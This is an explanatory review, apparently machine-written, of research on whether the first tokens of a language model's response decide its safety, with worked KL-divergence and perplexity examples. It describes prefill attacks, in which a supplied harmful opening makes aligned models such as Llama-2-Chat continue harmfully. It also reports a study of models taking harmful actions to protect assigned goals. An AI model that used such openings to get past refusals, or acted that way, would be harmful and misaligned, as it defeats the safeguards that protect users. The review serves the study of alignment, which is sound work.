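# Whether the Opening Tokens of a Response Decide Its Alignment, and What Follows for Decoding-Time Control

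## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and in ordinary use it never changes a piece it has already written. Since 2023, several research groups have argued that the first few pieces largely determine whether the model refuses a dangerous request or carries it out, and perhaps also whether the answer is true and useful. If so, a developer could make a model behave well by controlling only how its answers begin, which would take far less computing than retraining it, but anyone who wanted the model to behave badly could use the same method.

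### How a model writes a response

Tokens are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate how a model generates text with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In their simplified example, "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. A sampling step then picks one token at random according to those probabilities. If it picks "all", the program appends "all" to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token, with "the" now at 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

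Each choice therefore depends on all the choices before it, including the model's own. For a question x and a response of n tokens, the probability of the whole response is a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Splitting this product after the first k tokens gives the probability of the opening times the probability of the rest given the opening. Most of the dispute is about how much the rest can still vary once the opening is fixed. Researchers also disagree about k, which ranges from a single token to several hundred.

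Decoding is the step that uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. Decoding-time control means changing which tokens are chosen without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The simplest method is to adjust the temperature, a number that the program divides the model's raw scores by before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. At 0.1 it rises to 0.95, so the program nearly always picks it. More elaborate methods use a second model to score the candidate tokens or to write part of the response.

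A base model has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in very large amounts of text. Given a question, it may answer, but it may also repeat the question or add more questions. An aligned model has had further training to make it helpful, honest and harmless, usually first on instructions paired with good responses and then on pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better. Jurafsky and Martin use "alignment" only for the last of these stages. Research on opening tokens mostly compares a base model with the finished assistant, so "alignment training" there covers all the training in between.

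Because a model takes its own earlier tokens as input, someone else can write them. A prefill is text that a developer or experimenter places at the start of the model's response for the model to continue. Anthropic's *Create a Message* gives a harmless example in which the model must answer a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the Sun, and the response already begins "The best answer is (", so the next token is naturally a letter. An older guide, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefills for skipping preambles and enforcing data formats such as JSON. Some of the company's models now reject such requests with an error, but models with downloadable weights have no such barrier. Experimenters also use prefills to study these models, by fixing the first k tokens and observing how the response continues.

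### Perplexity and KL divergence

Two measures turn up again and again in this research. Perplexity expresses how unlikely a model finds a given text. It is the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to the text, with an n-th root to make texts of different lengths comparable:

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, the same as if there were two equally likely tokens at each step. If the first probability drops to 0.01 and the other three stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 5.3. So one unlikely token at the start can give a text high perplexity even when the rest is easy to predict.

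KL divergence compares two models' probabilities for the same next token. With P for the aligned model, Q for the base model, and a sum over every token v in the vocabulary:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × ln[P(v) / Q(v)]

The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and divide the possible first tokens into those that begin a refusal and those that do not. The aligned model refuses with probability 0.9 and the base model with probability 0.2:

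0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15 nats

Some tokens later, with the same refusal already under way, the aligned model continues it in the expected manner with probability 0.95 and the base model with probability 0.93:

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.93) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.07) ≈ 0.0202 − 0.0168 ≈ 0.003 nats

The divergence at the first token is more than three hundred times the divergence at the later one. A plot of divergence at every position, averaged over many responses, starts high and drops. Curves of this shape are the main evidence for the claim that a response's opening tokens decide its alignment.

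KL divergence is not symmetric (swapping the two models in the refusal example gives 1.36), so a study has to state which model comes first. It also depends on the text before the token, so a response written by the aligned model may give a different curve from a harmful response taken from another source. A value near zero means only that the two models assign nearly the same probabilities to the next token, even though the rest of the response may depend on that token.

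### Where the claim comes from

The claim grew out of a suspicion that alignment training does less than it seems to. Earlier in 2023, Zhou and colleagues had obtained good results from only 1,000 training examples and proposed that such training mainly teaches a model which formats to use with people. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, which is only partly about safety, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for direct evidence. They let an aligned model answer a query and checked, at each position, how highly the matching base model ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. Usually the base model ranked it first, and the two models disagreed less as the response went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment training teaches the manner of an assistant, while the knowledge comes mostly from the base model.

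In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called safety alignment shallow when training has changed the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few output tokens, enough to produce a basic refusal. Deep alignment would let a model recover after a harmful start. The Llama-2 and Gemma models they tested seemed shallowly aligned, and they regarded this as a defect to repair.

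Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, describe much the same pattern and state the claim most plainly, writing that the difficulty of producing aligned responses is "concentrated at the beginning of decoding". They measure difficulty by perplexity. They reason that a base model spreads its probability over all kinds of text, so a good answer is possible but often not the most likely output. When the model is given the start of a good answer (100 tokens in one of their tests), it can produce the rest more easily. They therefore proposed having a small aligned model write the opening and a large base model write the rest.

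These findings may not add up to a single claim. Lin and colleagues compared two models on the aligned model's own responses, Qi and colleagues compared them on harmful answers, and Song and colleagues asked how hard good answers are for a base model. Later writers tend to treat these findings as one. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as known that safety alignment in current models is shallow, but for this it cites the 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, which studied models from several generations back. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) is more careful, and says that standard training often produces shallow alignment.

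### Three things that "concentrated" can mean

Someone who calls alignment "concentrated" in the opening may mean that training changed the model mainly there. The KL divergence between the aligned and base models at each token position measures that change.

The word can also mean that the outcome becomes fixed there, which needs a different measure. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) provides one. It takes the first t tokens of a response and averages the harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the finished responses the model might produce from them. Each new token raises this expected harm, lowers it, or leaves it unchanged. Young calls the average squared change at a position its harm information. The harm horizon is the position after which no token changes the expected harm. Harm information summed over all positions equals the total variance of harm across responses, so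 it shows how much of that variance arises at each position. The same calculation works for truth or usefulness.

The word may also mean that intervening in the opening improves the finished response more than the same amount of intervention elsewhere. Only an experiment that intervenes can establish this, and the result will depend on which tool it uses.

An invented example shows that the token where two models diverge most can carry no information about whether the answer is true. A user asks for the capital of Australia. The aligned model begins with a friendly phrase with probability 0.9, and the base model does so with probability 0.2. Both models then write "The capital of Australia is" and continue with "Canberra" with probability 0.7 or "Sydney" with probability 0.3. Training changed only the greeting, so the divergence is 1.15 nats there, as in the refusal example, and zero at the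 city. But the truth of the answer depends only on the city. The expected truth is 0.7 until the city is named, with or without a greeting, and then becomes 1 or 0. On Young's measure, with truth in place of harm, the greeting carries no information and the city carries all of it, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

Rewriting the greeting would achieve nothing. Correcting the city during generation would work, but the controller would have to recognize the decisive token as it appeared. A program that looks the fact up after the sentence is finished would not have to do this. In this response, training acted at the start, a token in the middle decided the outcome, and the best time to intervene may well be the end.

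Refusals fit the claim best, because the three places tend to coincide there. Training makes "I cannot" more likely, a response that begins with those words seldom turns harmful, and a controller can produce a refusal just by writing them. In other responses, the places can differ. Lin and colleagues found that one of the tokens training shifted most often is the start of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder after the substance of the response has been written. *EOPSA* (2026) sorted the positions at which a student model diverged strongly from its teacher. Safety-critical tokens accounted for 29% of these positions and 48% of the total divergence, and the rest was stylistic. The two models were part of one training procedure, not an aligned model and its base, so the shares do not transfer to that comparison. They are still a good reason not to assume that a high KL value marks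 an important token.

Young derives a link between the positions where training changes a model and the positions that determine whether its response is harmful. For a simplified training objective with weak pressure against harm, the divergence at a position is at most a multiple of that position's harm information, so positions with no harm information stay close to the base model. This is only an upper bound, so a position with high harm information can still have a small divergence. The result also assumes that training penalizes only harm and departures from the base model. Real alignment training also rewards style, so a greeting can have a large divergence.

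### The argument in four premises

Song and colleagues do not lay their case out formally. Reconstructed, it has four premises, the last of which doubles as the conclusion:

1. Aligned and base models differ mainly in the opening of a response.
2. The opening largely fixes the rest.
3. This holds for falsehood and relevance as well as for harm.
4. So controlling the opening achieves most of what controlling the whole response would, at less cost.

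The argument moves from a fact about training to a fact about outcomes, and then to a recommendation about interventions. Because the word "concentrated" can describe all three, the steps between them are easy to miss.

The premise that aligned and base models differ mainly in the opening of a response is the most directly measured, but the argument depends on it least. If the opening determines what follows, a controller can exploit that wherever the two models differ; otherwise, aligning the opening does little for the rest of the response. Whether the premise holds also depends on how the model was trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports a method that raised the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 by a factor of 2.7. The model in *ShallowDefend* assesses a request before deciding on it, and the divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions peaks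 near the token that states the decision. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about safety, whose divergence from its base stays high throughout its responses to safety questions.

The claim depends mostly on the idea that the opening determines the rest of the response. A controller needs this to be true of good openings, while an attacker needs it to be true of bad ones. Neither implies the other, since a model could follow a good opening and still recover from a bad one. Qi and colleagues found both effects in the models they tested. Starting the response with a refusal made even base models mostly safe, and starting it with harmful text often led aligned models to continue harmfully. "Largely" is also open to interpretation, because a model that recovers from half of its bad openings is very different from one that never does.

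The claim has the least initial support when it is extended to falsehood and relevance. Song and colleagues say alignment should prevent offensive, false and meaningless content, but the preliminary experiment behind their claim scores responses with a general reward model and doesn't report the three separately. A refusal is a single decision that normally appears at the start of a response, whereas a long factual answer contains many separate assertions, any of which can be wrong even if the answer began well.

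The final premise is a comparison, and it depends heavily on how long the opening is. Controlling five tokens of a 500-token response means controlling one percent of it. But Song and colleagues let their small model draft up to 512 tokens by default, which is also their limit for an entire response on several of their benchmarks. A longer opening makes it more plausible that the rest will follow, but it leaves less of the response on which to save effort.

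## Where aligned and base models differ within a response

Lin and colleagues studied where alignment training had changed a model by checking how the base model ranked each token the aligned model chose. They used 1,000 questions and three pairs of models, each model with about seven billion parameters: Llama-2 and Llama-2-Chat, Llama-2 and Vicuna, and Mistral and Mistral-Instruct. The aligned model always chose its most probable token, and the base model ranked that token given the same preceding text. They call a position unshifted if the base model ranks the token first, marginal if it ranks the token second or third, and shifted if it ranks the token lower.

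On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. The paper reports that roughly 5% to 7% of positions were shifted in each of the three pairs. Most shifted tokens concerned manner or caution: "Thank", "However", "Here", the "1" that starts a numbered list, "sorry", "cannot". Tokens that carry knowledge were mostly unshifted. In an example whose answer is "Chihuahua", the breed's name and the figures for its weight and length were all at unshifted positions.

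As the response went on, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell, and the base model's probability for the aligned model's token rose, eventually reaching nearly 1. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's token ranked higher than fifth, on average, among the base model's predictions.

On this evidence, the premise holds on average, but 5% of the tokens in a 300-token response is still 15 tokens. Even if all of the first five tokens are shifted, ten more shifted tokens come later. Rank is also a coarse measure, because a position counts as unshifted whether the base model gives the top token a probability of 0.3 or 0.99. At 0.3, a base model that samples its tokens would often choose a different one.

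The agreement also depends on the preceding text. The base model predicts "Chihuahua" after reading a lead-in that the aligned model wrote, and Lin and colleagues note that it answers fluently once the words "Thank you for asking! The" are in place. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) qualifies their view that training mainly teaches style. Adding only the superficial part of alignment to a base model was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the resulting model still did worse than the fully aligned model on mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering.

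Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same method to newer models in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*. They found that the mismatch between an instruction-tuned model and a base model still falls with position and stays low, but for a model trained to reason at length, it falls to about 0.2 and then rises back to about 0.3.

### The same curve on harmful answers

Aligned models rarely begin a harmful answer, so their own responses reveal little about how they would continue one. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that the aligned version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". They therefore generated a harmful answer to each request with a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. At each position in these answers, they computed the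 KL divergence between the aligned and base models' predictions for the next token, given the request and the answer so far. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later.

This curve has the same shape as the one from Lin and colleagues, but its low tail means something different. In a good response by the aligned model, a small divergence late in the text means that the base model would continue it in much the same way, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to steer a base model with a good opening. In a harmful answer, it means that the aligned model predicts the next harmful token much as the base model does. A model could have either property without the other, so the two curves don't confirm each other, though both support the premise.

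Qi and colleagues describe their result as a budget: most of the KL divergence that safety training can "spend" goes on the first few tokens. The metaphor relies on a mathematical identity. If the aligned model itself writes the text, the KL divergence between the two models' whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at all positions:

KL(whole response) = E[KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₙ]

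Here KLₜ is the divergence at position t, and E is the average over responses that the aligned model writes. The sum doesn't have that meaning on answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, because the aligned model would almost never reach those positions on its own. The curve is good evidence that training barely changed the model's predictions in the later parts of these harmful answers, but it isn't a breakdown of everything that training changed.

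Two later studies found the same early peak under different conditions. *SafeCOMM* (2025) used unsafe telecommunications prompts to compare three models fine-tuned on data from that field with their unaligned base. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and then dropped quickly. But the fine-tuning had weakened the models' safety, so the peak may partly be what remained of an earlier, stronger alignment.

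In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 500 harmful answers that a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had written itself. They compared the model's predictions on these answers with those of an identical copy that had a safety instruction in its prompt. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after position 30. Because the two copies had the same weights, this result shows where an instruction changes the model's predictions, and training may change them at different positions.

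Fu and colleagues also checked whether the peak comes from the position or from the words that usually occur there. For each of the tokens with the highest divergence, they separated the amount typical of its position from the excess specific to that token. The excess was much larger, and it was greatest for words that typically begin a compliant answer and for formatting marks, such as the asterisks that produce bold type. The opening may stand out largely because such words tend to occur there. If so, a method that detects these words could work better than one based on position.

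### Does the aligned text get easier, or does any text?

Song and colleagues tested how readily a base model generates well-aligned text. They used more than 700 prompts from their own dataset, each paired with a well-aligned response, and kept the first 100 tokens of each response. A base model generated nine other 100-token openings for each prompt. The researchers ranked the ten openings by average perplexity, and separately by the score that a reward model, which predicts human preferences, gave to the full response continued from each opening. The aligned openings led to preferred responses, but Song and colleagues describe their perplexity rank as "mediocre" and conclude that base models struggle to generate such openings.

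A middling rank is weak evidence that aligned openings are hard for the base model to produce. If the aligned opening were a tenth sample from the base model, its average rank would be 5.5 out of ten, so an opening ranked near the middle is about as probable per token as what the base model usually writes. The obstacle seems to be the large number of other possible openings, most of them worse. That fits the reasoning Song and colleagues give, but it is a different problem from aligned openings being hard to produce. If the number of alternatives is the problem, sampling several openings and keeping the best might work as well as using a second model.

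The reward ranking also has problems. The reward model scored the whole response, including the 100 tokens the base model did not write, so a good opening raised the score even if it didn't improve the continuation. The same reward model had also sorted the dataset's responses into preferred and rejected ones, and the aligned responses in this experiment were probably the preferred ones. If so, they had been selected by the same standard that was later used to judge them. Scoring only the continuation, with a different reward model, would have been a better test.

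In the second half of the experiment, the researchers fed the aligned responses to the base model token by token and computed its mean perplexity on the next 50 tokens at each point. Perplexity fell as the model received more of the response, most steeply at the beginning. *Well Begun is Half Done* takes its title from this result. The experiment lacks a comparison with text that is not well aligned, which matters because any text may become easier to predict once a model has its opening.

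Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for a different purpose in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They took 256 harmful requests, each with both a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, assigned to each next token in those responses. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability rose sharply after the first positions and settled at a much higher level. A falling perplexity curve is therefore not specific to aligned text. To show that a good opening has a special effect, the curve would have to fall faster for good responses than for bad ones on the same prompts, and Song and colleagues report no such contrast.

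### How alignment narrows the continuations

The general tendency and the effect of alignment can be pulled apart, and Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, do so with a measure called the branching factor. It starts from entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens and zero when it puts everything on one:

H = −Σ P(v) × ln P(v)

The branching factor can be read as the number of plausible next tokens at a typical step. It is e raised to the average entropy per token, so if two tokens are equally likely at every step, it is 2. Unlike perplexity, which is calculated on a given text, the branching factor is calculated over the text the model itself would write.

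Yang and colleagues found that alignment cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall across several tasks, including exam questions, news and stories. At the start of a response, the cut could be as large as tenfold, from 12 options per token to 1.2. Over five tokens, 12 options per token make about 250,000 equally likely openings, while 1.2 make between two and three. This is perhaps the most vivid evidence for the premise, and it doesn't depend on the choice of a reference text. The team worked mainly with Llama-2 and Llama-3 but found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B and, in a milder form, in OLMo-2.

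The training stage that narrows the model most varies between models. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each stage on a story-writing task, using OLMo-2's public checkpoints from between the stages. In the 7B model, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, lowered the branching factor by 42.3%, and later training on preferences lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, preference training had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

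Because aligned models have so few alternatives left, sampler settings should matter less to their accuracy, and for large models they do. Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and stopped cutting off the least likely tokens. On science and mathematics questions, the base Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5% accuracy, while its aligned version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The smaller aligned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fell further, from 63.0% to 50.5%.

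The branching factor also tends to decline as a response grows longer, but alignment is not the main cause. Base models show the same decline, even when the prompt is a string of random characters and there is no task for alignment to act on. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones, the branching factor jumped and then generally fell again in both base and aligned models. (The Qwen3-4B-Instruct result was hard to interpret because its branching factor stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4.) They conclude that a model narrows its own options by conditioning on what it has already written, and that alignment lowers the starting level and makes the early decline steeper.

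Some of the drop in perplexity that Song and colleagues measured would probably occur with a base model in the middle of any text. Alignment accounts only for the gap between the base and aligned models at the same position, and their experiment did not measure that gap.

### What an average curve hides

These curves are averages over many responses, and an average can slope down smoothly even when no single response does. If each response had one large shift after the opening, at a different place each time, averaging a thousand responses would spread those shifts into a low, flat tail.

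A similar pattern appears in models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it in this way, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence with a maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69). The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one model and more than 98% for the other. On average, it was highest near the start, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. In individual responses, however, high values occurred sporadically throughout.

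The training method also matters. When the same team fine-tuned the model on example solutions instead, divergence was higher across the whole response, with a peak still visible at the start. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in Qwen3-14B. Fine-tuning on examples changed token ranks at many positions throughout the response, while reinforcement learning changed far fewer. Neither study is about safety training, but both are evidence against assuming that every kind of further training produces a front-loaded curve.

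Safety training can depart from the pattern too. In *SAVeR²*, the safety-trained reasoning model diverges strongly from its base throughout its responses to safety questions, but stays very close to it on general ones. In *ShallowDefend*, how deep the training appears to go depends on which models are compared. The aligned and unaligned versions of its model converge after the decision on a request, but both remain far from the original base model from the first token to the last, because they assess the request before answering and the base model answers at once.

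Small divergences late in a response can add up to more than the large one at the start. If the divergence is 1.15 nats at the first token of a refusal and only 0.01 at each of the next 299, the later tokens total 2.99 nats, more than two and a half times the first. Whether a model differs from its base "mainly" in the opening therefore depends on whether one compares single positions or adds them up, and published curves nearly always show single positions.

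A small divergence can also hide a change that matters a great deal. Suppose that at some late position the base model begins a dangerous piece of advice with probability 0.01, and that training has cut this to 0.001:

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ −0.0023 + 0.0090 ≈ 0.007 nats

Training has made the bad event ten times rarer, and on a plot scaled to fit the first token the change would be invisible.

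Swapping tokens between the models is the only way to tell which differences affect the result. The Qwen team had the base model write solutions to problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' predictions diverged beyond a threshold. With the less heavily changed of the team's two trained models, an average of 38 substitutions per solution, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from about 8% to over 25%, the trained model's own level. Substituting 29 base-model tokens into the trained model's solutions was enough to lower its accuracy to about 8%, although most of those tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

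The first few substitutions measurably improved accuracy, which kept rising steadily as the number of substitutions grew. There was no point after which the solution was suddenly safe from error. On these problems, a controller that intervened only at the opening would have achieved only part of the gain.

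## When a response becomes committed to harm or to refusal

KL curves show where training changed a model, but not whether the opening of a response determines what follows. Testing that requires fixing the opening, letting the model continue, and measuring the outcome.

### Measuring commitment

With Harm for the score of the finished response, from 0 to 1, Young's expected harm after t tokens of a response to a fixed prompt is

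hₜ = E[Harm | y₁ … yₜ]

Before the first token, h₀ is the average harm over all responses to the prompt. After the last token, hₙ is the score of the finished response. Each token changes the expectation by

Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁

and the harm information at position t is the mean square of that change:

Iₜ = E[Δₜ²]

The change itself averages zero, because hₜ₋₁ is already the mean of the values that hₜ can take. It follows that changes at different positions are uncorrelated, which is why their mean squares add up to the total variance:

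Var(Harm) = I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ

This gives commitment a number. After k tokens, it is the share of the variance that the first k terms account for.

Suppose half of a model's responses to some request are harmful (score 1) and half are harmless (score 0). Then h₀ is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the first token moves expected harm to either 0.02 or 0.98, with equal probability, the change is 0.48 each way, and I₁ = 0.48² = 0.2304, or 92% of the variance. If the first token moves expected harm only to 0.45 or 0.55, then I₁ = 0.05² = 0.0025, or 1% of the variance, and the other 99% depends on later tokens.

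The harm horizon is the smallest k for which Iₜ is zero at every later position. Young proves that this condition holds exactly when the first k tokens completely determine the harm score. The condition is very strict. In the first example, a variance of 0.0196 remains after the first token, so the horizon lies further on, even though the response is nearly certain to turn out as it began. A model that samples from its full probability distribution always has some small chance of changing course, which can push the strict horizon almost to the end of the response. A threshold such as 95% of the variance is more useful in practice. The strict version matters mainly for Young's proof that training against harm has no direct effect beyond the horizon.

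Expected harm also depends on the model, because the average is over that model's own continuations. The same ten words may commit a base model to a harmful answer but leave an aligned model able to stop.

### What models write after a supplied opening

The simplest way to estimate hₖ for an opening is to fix that opening and count how often the finished response is harmful. Qi and colleagues did this with refusal openings for base models and harmful openings for aligned models.

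The first test started the base models' responses to 330 harmful requests with one of five short refusals. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a supplied refusal, and to between 2.1% and 16.4% with one, depending on the wording. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The models had no safety training, so this effect must come from what they had learned by predicting ordinary text, in which people who begin by refusing rarely go on to do what was asked.

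The wording made a large difference. After "I apologize", both base models still produced harmful answers to about 14% of the requests. After "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates were 2.1% for Llama-2 and 1.0% for Gemma, because the longer phrase rules out an answer that could still follow an apology. The meaning of the opening seems to commit the response, and a few more tokens help only if they make that meaning clearer.

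Later work supports the idea that openings affect responses through associations in the training data. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, replaced the word "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of a base model's training data, where "okay" often introduced worked reasoning. They then started the model's answers to mathematics problems with "Chicken". Accuracy was 2.4% without the edit to the training data and 37.2% with it. In a case study on safety, different openings led base models to refuse or comply in distinct ways, which corresponded to different types of training data. An opening may work by indicating what kind of document the model is continuing.

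For the second test, Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model, the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The model gave no harmful answers to the same requests when it wrote its own openings. The table shows how often it continued the supplied tokens into a harmful answer, and the average increase per token from a starting rate of about zero.

| Supplied tokens | Harmful responses | Average rise per added token |
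|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 51.5% | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 56.1% | 0.5 points |
| 40 | 57.0% | 0.05 points |

Nearly three quarters of the final effect was present after five tokens. This is strong evidence that a bad opening matters, but how much commitment the result implies depends on why the curve levels off far below 100%.

The scoring partly explains this. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so a continuation that stayed on topic but gave vague or incomplete help counted as safe. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo also wrote the supplied text, and Llama-2 may continue another model's text less readily than its own. Some responses presumably returned to a refusal, but the published rates don't separate these from weak answers. However, the test left out the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and leaving it out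 tends to raise the rate of harmful responses.

The average may also hide differences between requests. Harm might always follow the 40 tokens for 57% of the requests and never for the rest. In that case, the request and the opening together determine whether the response is harmful, and no variance remains. Alternatively, every request might have a 57% chance of a harmful response, which leaves a variance of 0.57 × 0.43 ≈ 0.245, close to the maximum of 0.25. A flat curve is compatible with either case. Sampling many continuations of each opening and reporting the results by request would distinguish the two.

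Under some assumptions, these rates can be converted into commitment. Suppose a model writes a bad opening with a small probability q, harm follows a bad opening with probability r, and harm never follows any other opening. The opening then accounts for a share r(1 − q)/(1 − qr) of the variance in harm, which is very close to r when q is small. So if Llama-2's own rare bad openings led to harm as often as the supplied ones, the first five tokens would account for about 42% of the variance, and the first 40 for about 57%. These are large shares for so few tokens, but much of the outcome would still be undecided.

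A token can commit a response much more strongly when it explicitly names what comes next. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports a two-stage test in which the model first chooses between a harmful action and a refusal in a single token, then writes a command to a software tool that carries out one or the other. When the experimenters inserted the token for the harmful choice, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time. When they inserted the token for refusal, it took the harmful action about 3% of the time. If the model made each choice equally often, the token would account for roughly 90% of the variance in whether it took the harmful action, much as in the first worked example. But the test's format requires the first token to state the action, and the opening words of an ordinary answer seldom do that.

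### Whether the prompt has already settled it

Young's measure covers only the variation in harm among responses to one request, and Young offers no rule for combining requests. By the law of total variance, the variance of harm across all requests and responses is the variance of h₀ between requests plus the average variance within each request.

Suppose that half of all requests have an expected harm of 0.02 before the first token, and the other half have 0.98. By the same arithmetic as before, the difference between requests accounts for 0.2304 of the total variance of 0.25, and the tokens account for only 0.0196. The prompt would have settled the outcome, and the first token would only reveal it. Someone who looked only at the responses would find that the first token predicted the outcome almost perfectly and might mistake it for the cause.

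Real models often come close to this. *SDialog* (2025) reports that on harmful requests, Llama-3 8B Instruct gave "I" (as in "I'm sorry") an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its response. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26. So before the model has written anything in response to a typical harmful request, most of its probability is already on the word that usually begins a refusal.

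Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, trained a simple classifier to predict the type of response from first-token probabilities. Its F1 score for refusals, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.987 to 0.999 across models. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which only the 20 most probable tokens were available. However, prompts from a set of harmful requests counted as refusals whether or not the model refused them, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize harmful requests.

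A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids this problem and shows that the first-token probabilities reflect more than whether a topic is dangerous. The researchers asked for a Black Forest cake recipe, once with no restrictions and once with an instruction not to provide that recipe. With the instruction, the probabilities moved towards those for refusals, although the request was the same and harmless. Requests that lacked necessary information, such as one to translate a sentence that the user had not included, also had probabilities close to those for refusals.

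A refusal can be predicted even earlier, from the model's internal state before the response begins. A model computes a long list of numbers for each token it reads, and a probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the numbers for the last token of the prompt in seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B. Given one prompt that the model refuses and one that it doesn't, each model's probe scores the refused prompt higher more than 99% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, "sorry" became the leading prediction only at the 22nd or 23rd of 28 layers, which Howard and colleagues take as a sign that the refusal comes before its wording.

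Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, let their probe abstain when its confidence was low. On malicious and benign prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, it made a prediction in 83% of cases, and more than 90% of those predictions matched the model's later behavior. On questions that might be unanswerable, it made predictions much less often, in 44% of cases on one dataset and just over 15% on another.

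A probe of a model's internal state can predict refusal simply by detecting the topic of the request. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests for this by comparing predictions from the internal state with predictions from word statistics in the prompt, though it uses questions that a model may be unable to answer, not harmful ones. The internal state predicted whether the model would refuse or invent an answer 7.4 percentage points more accurately, so it contained information about the coming response that the word statistics didn't. The same control would strengthen the evidence about harmful requests.

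### Predictable is not the same as settled

Howard and colleagues' probe predicts the response that a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. The prompt fully determines that response, so it is always predictable in principle. The result shows that a simple probe can read the outcome from the model's state, but it provides little evidence about how often random sampling would produce a different outcome.

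They also tested sampling at a temperature of 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens much more probable than usual. For each model, they took the prompts it refused when it always chose the most probable token, and sampled ten responses to each. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts produced at least one coherent response that was not a refusal, though on average 91.9% of individual samples were still refusals. The prompt therefore made refusal very likely, but not certain for every request.

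Results are similar under more ordinary settings. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and collected 20 responses per prompt from each model. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label. Some of this variation is noise from hardware rounding and inconsistent labelling, which changed the label for 5% to 12% of prompts even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token.

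Instability varied with the type of request. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses have the same label. By that standard, 89% of the copyright-related requests were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. So when a model clearly recognizes a request as dangerous, the prompt largely determines whether it refuses. The response's tokens matter most on borderline requests, where people might also disagree about whether the model should refuse.

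### Recognizing harm and refusing it
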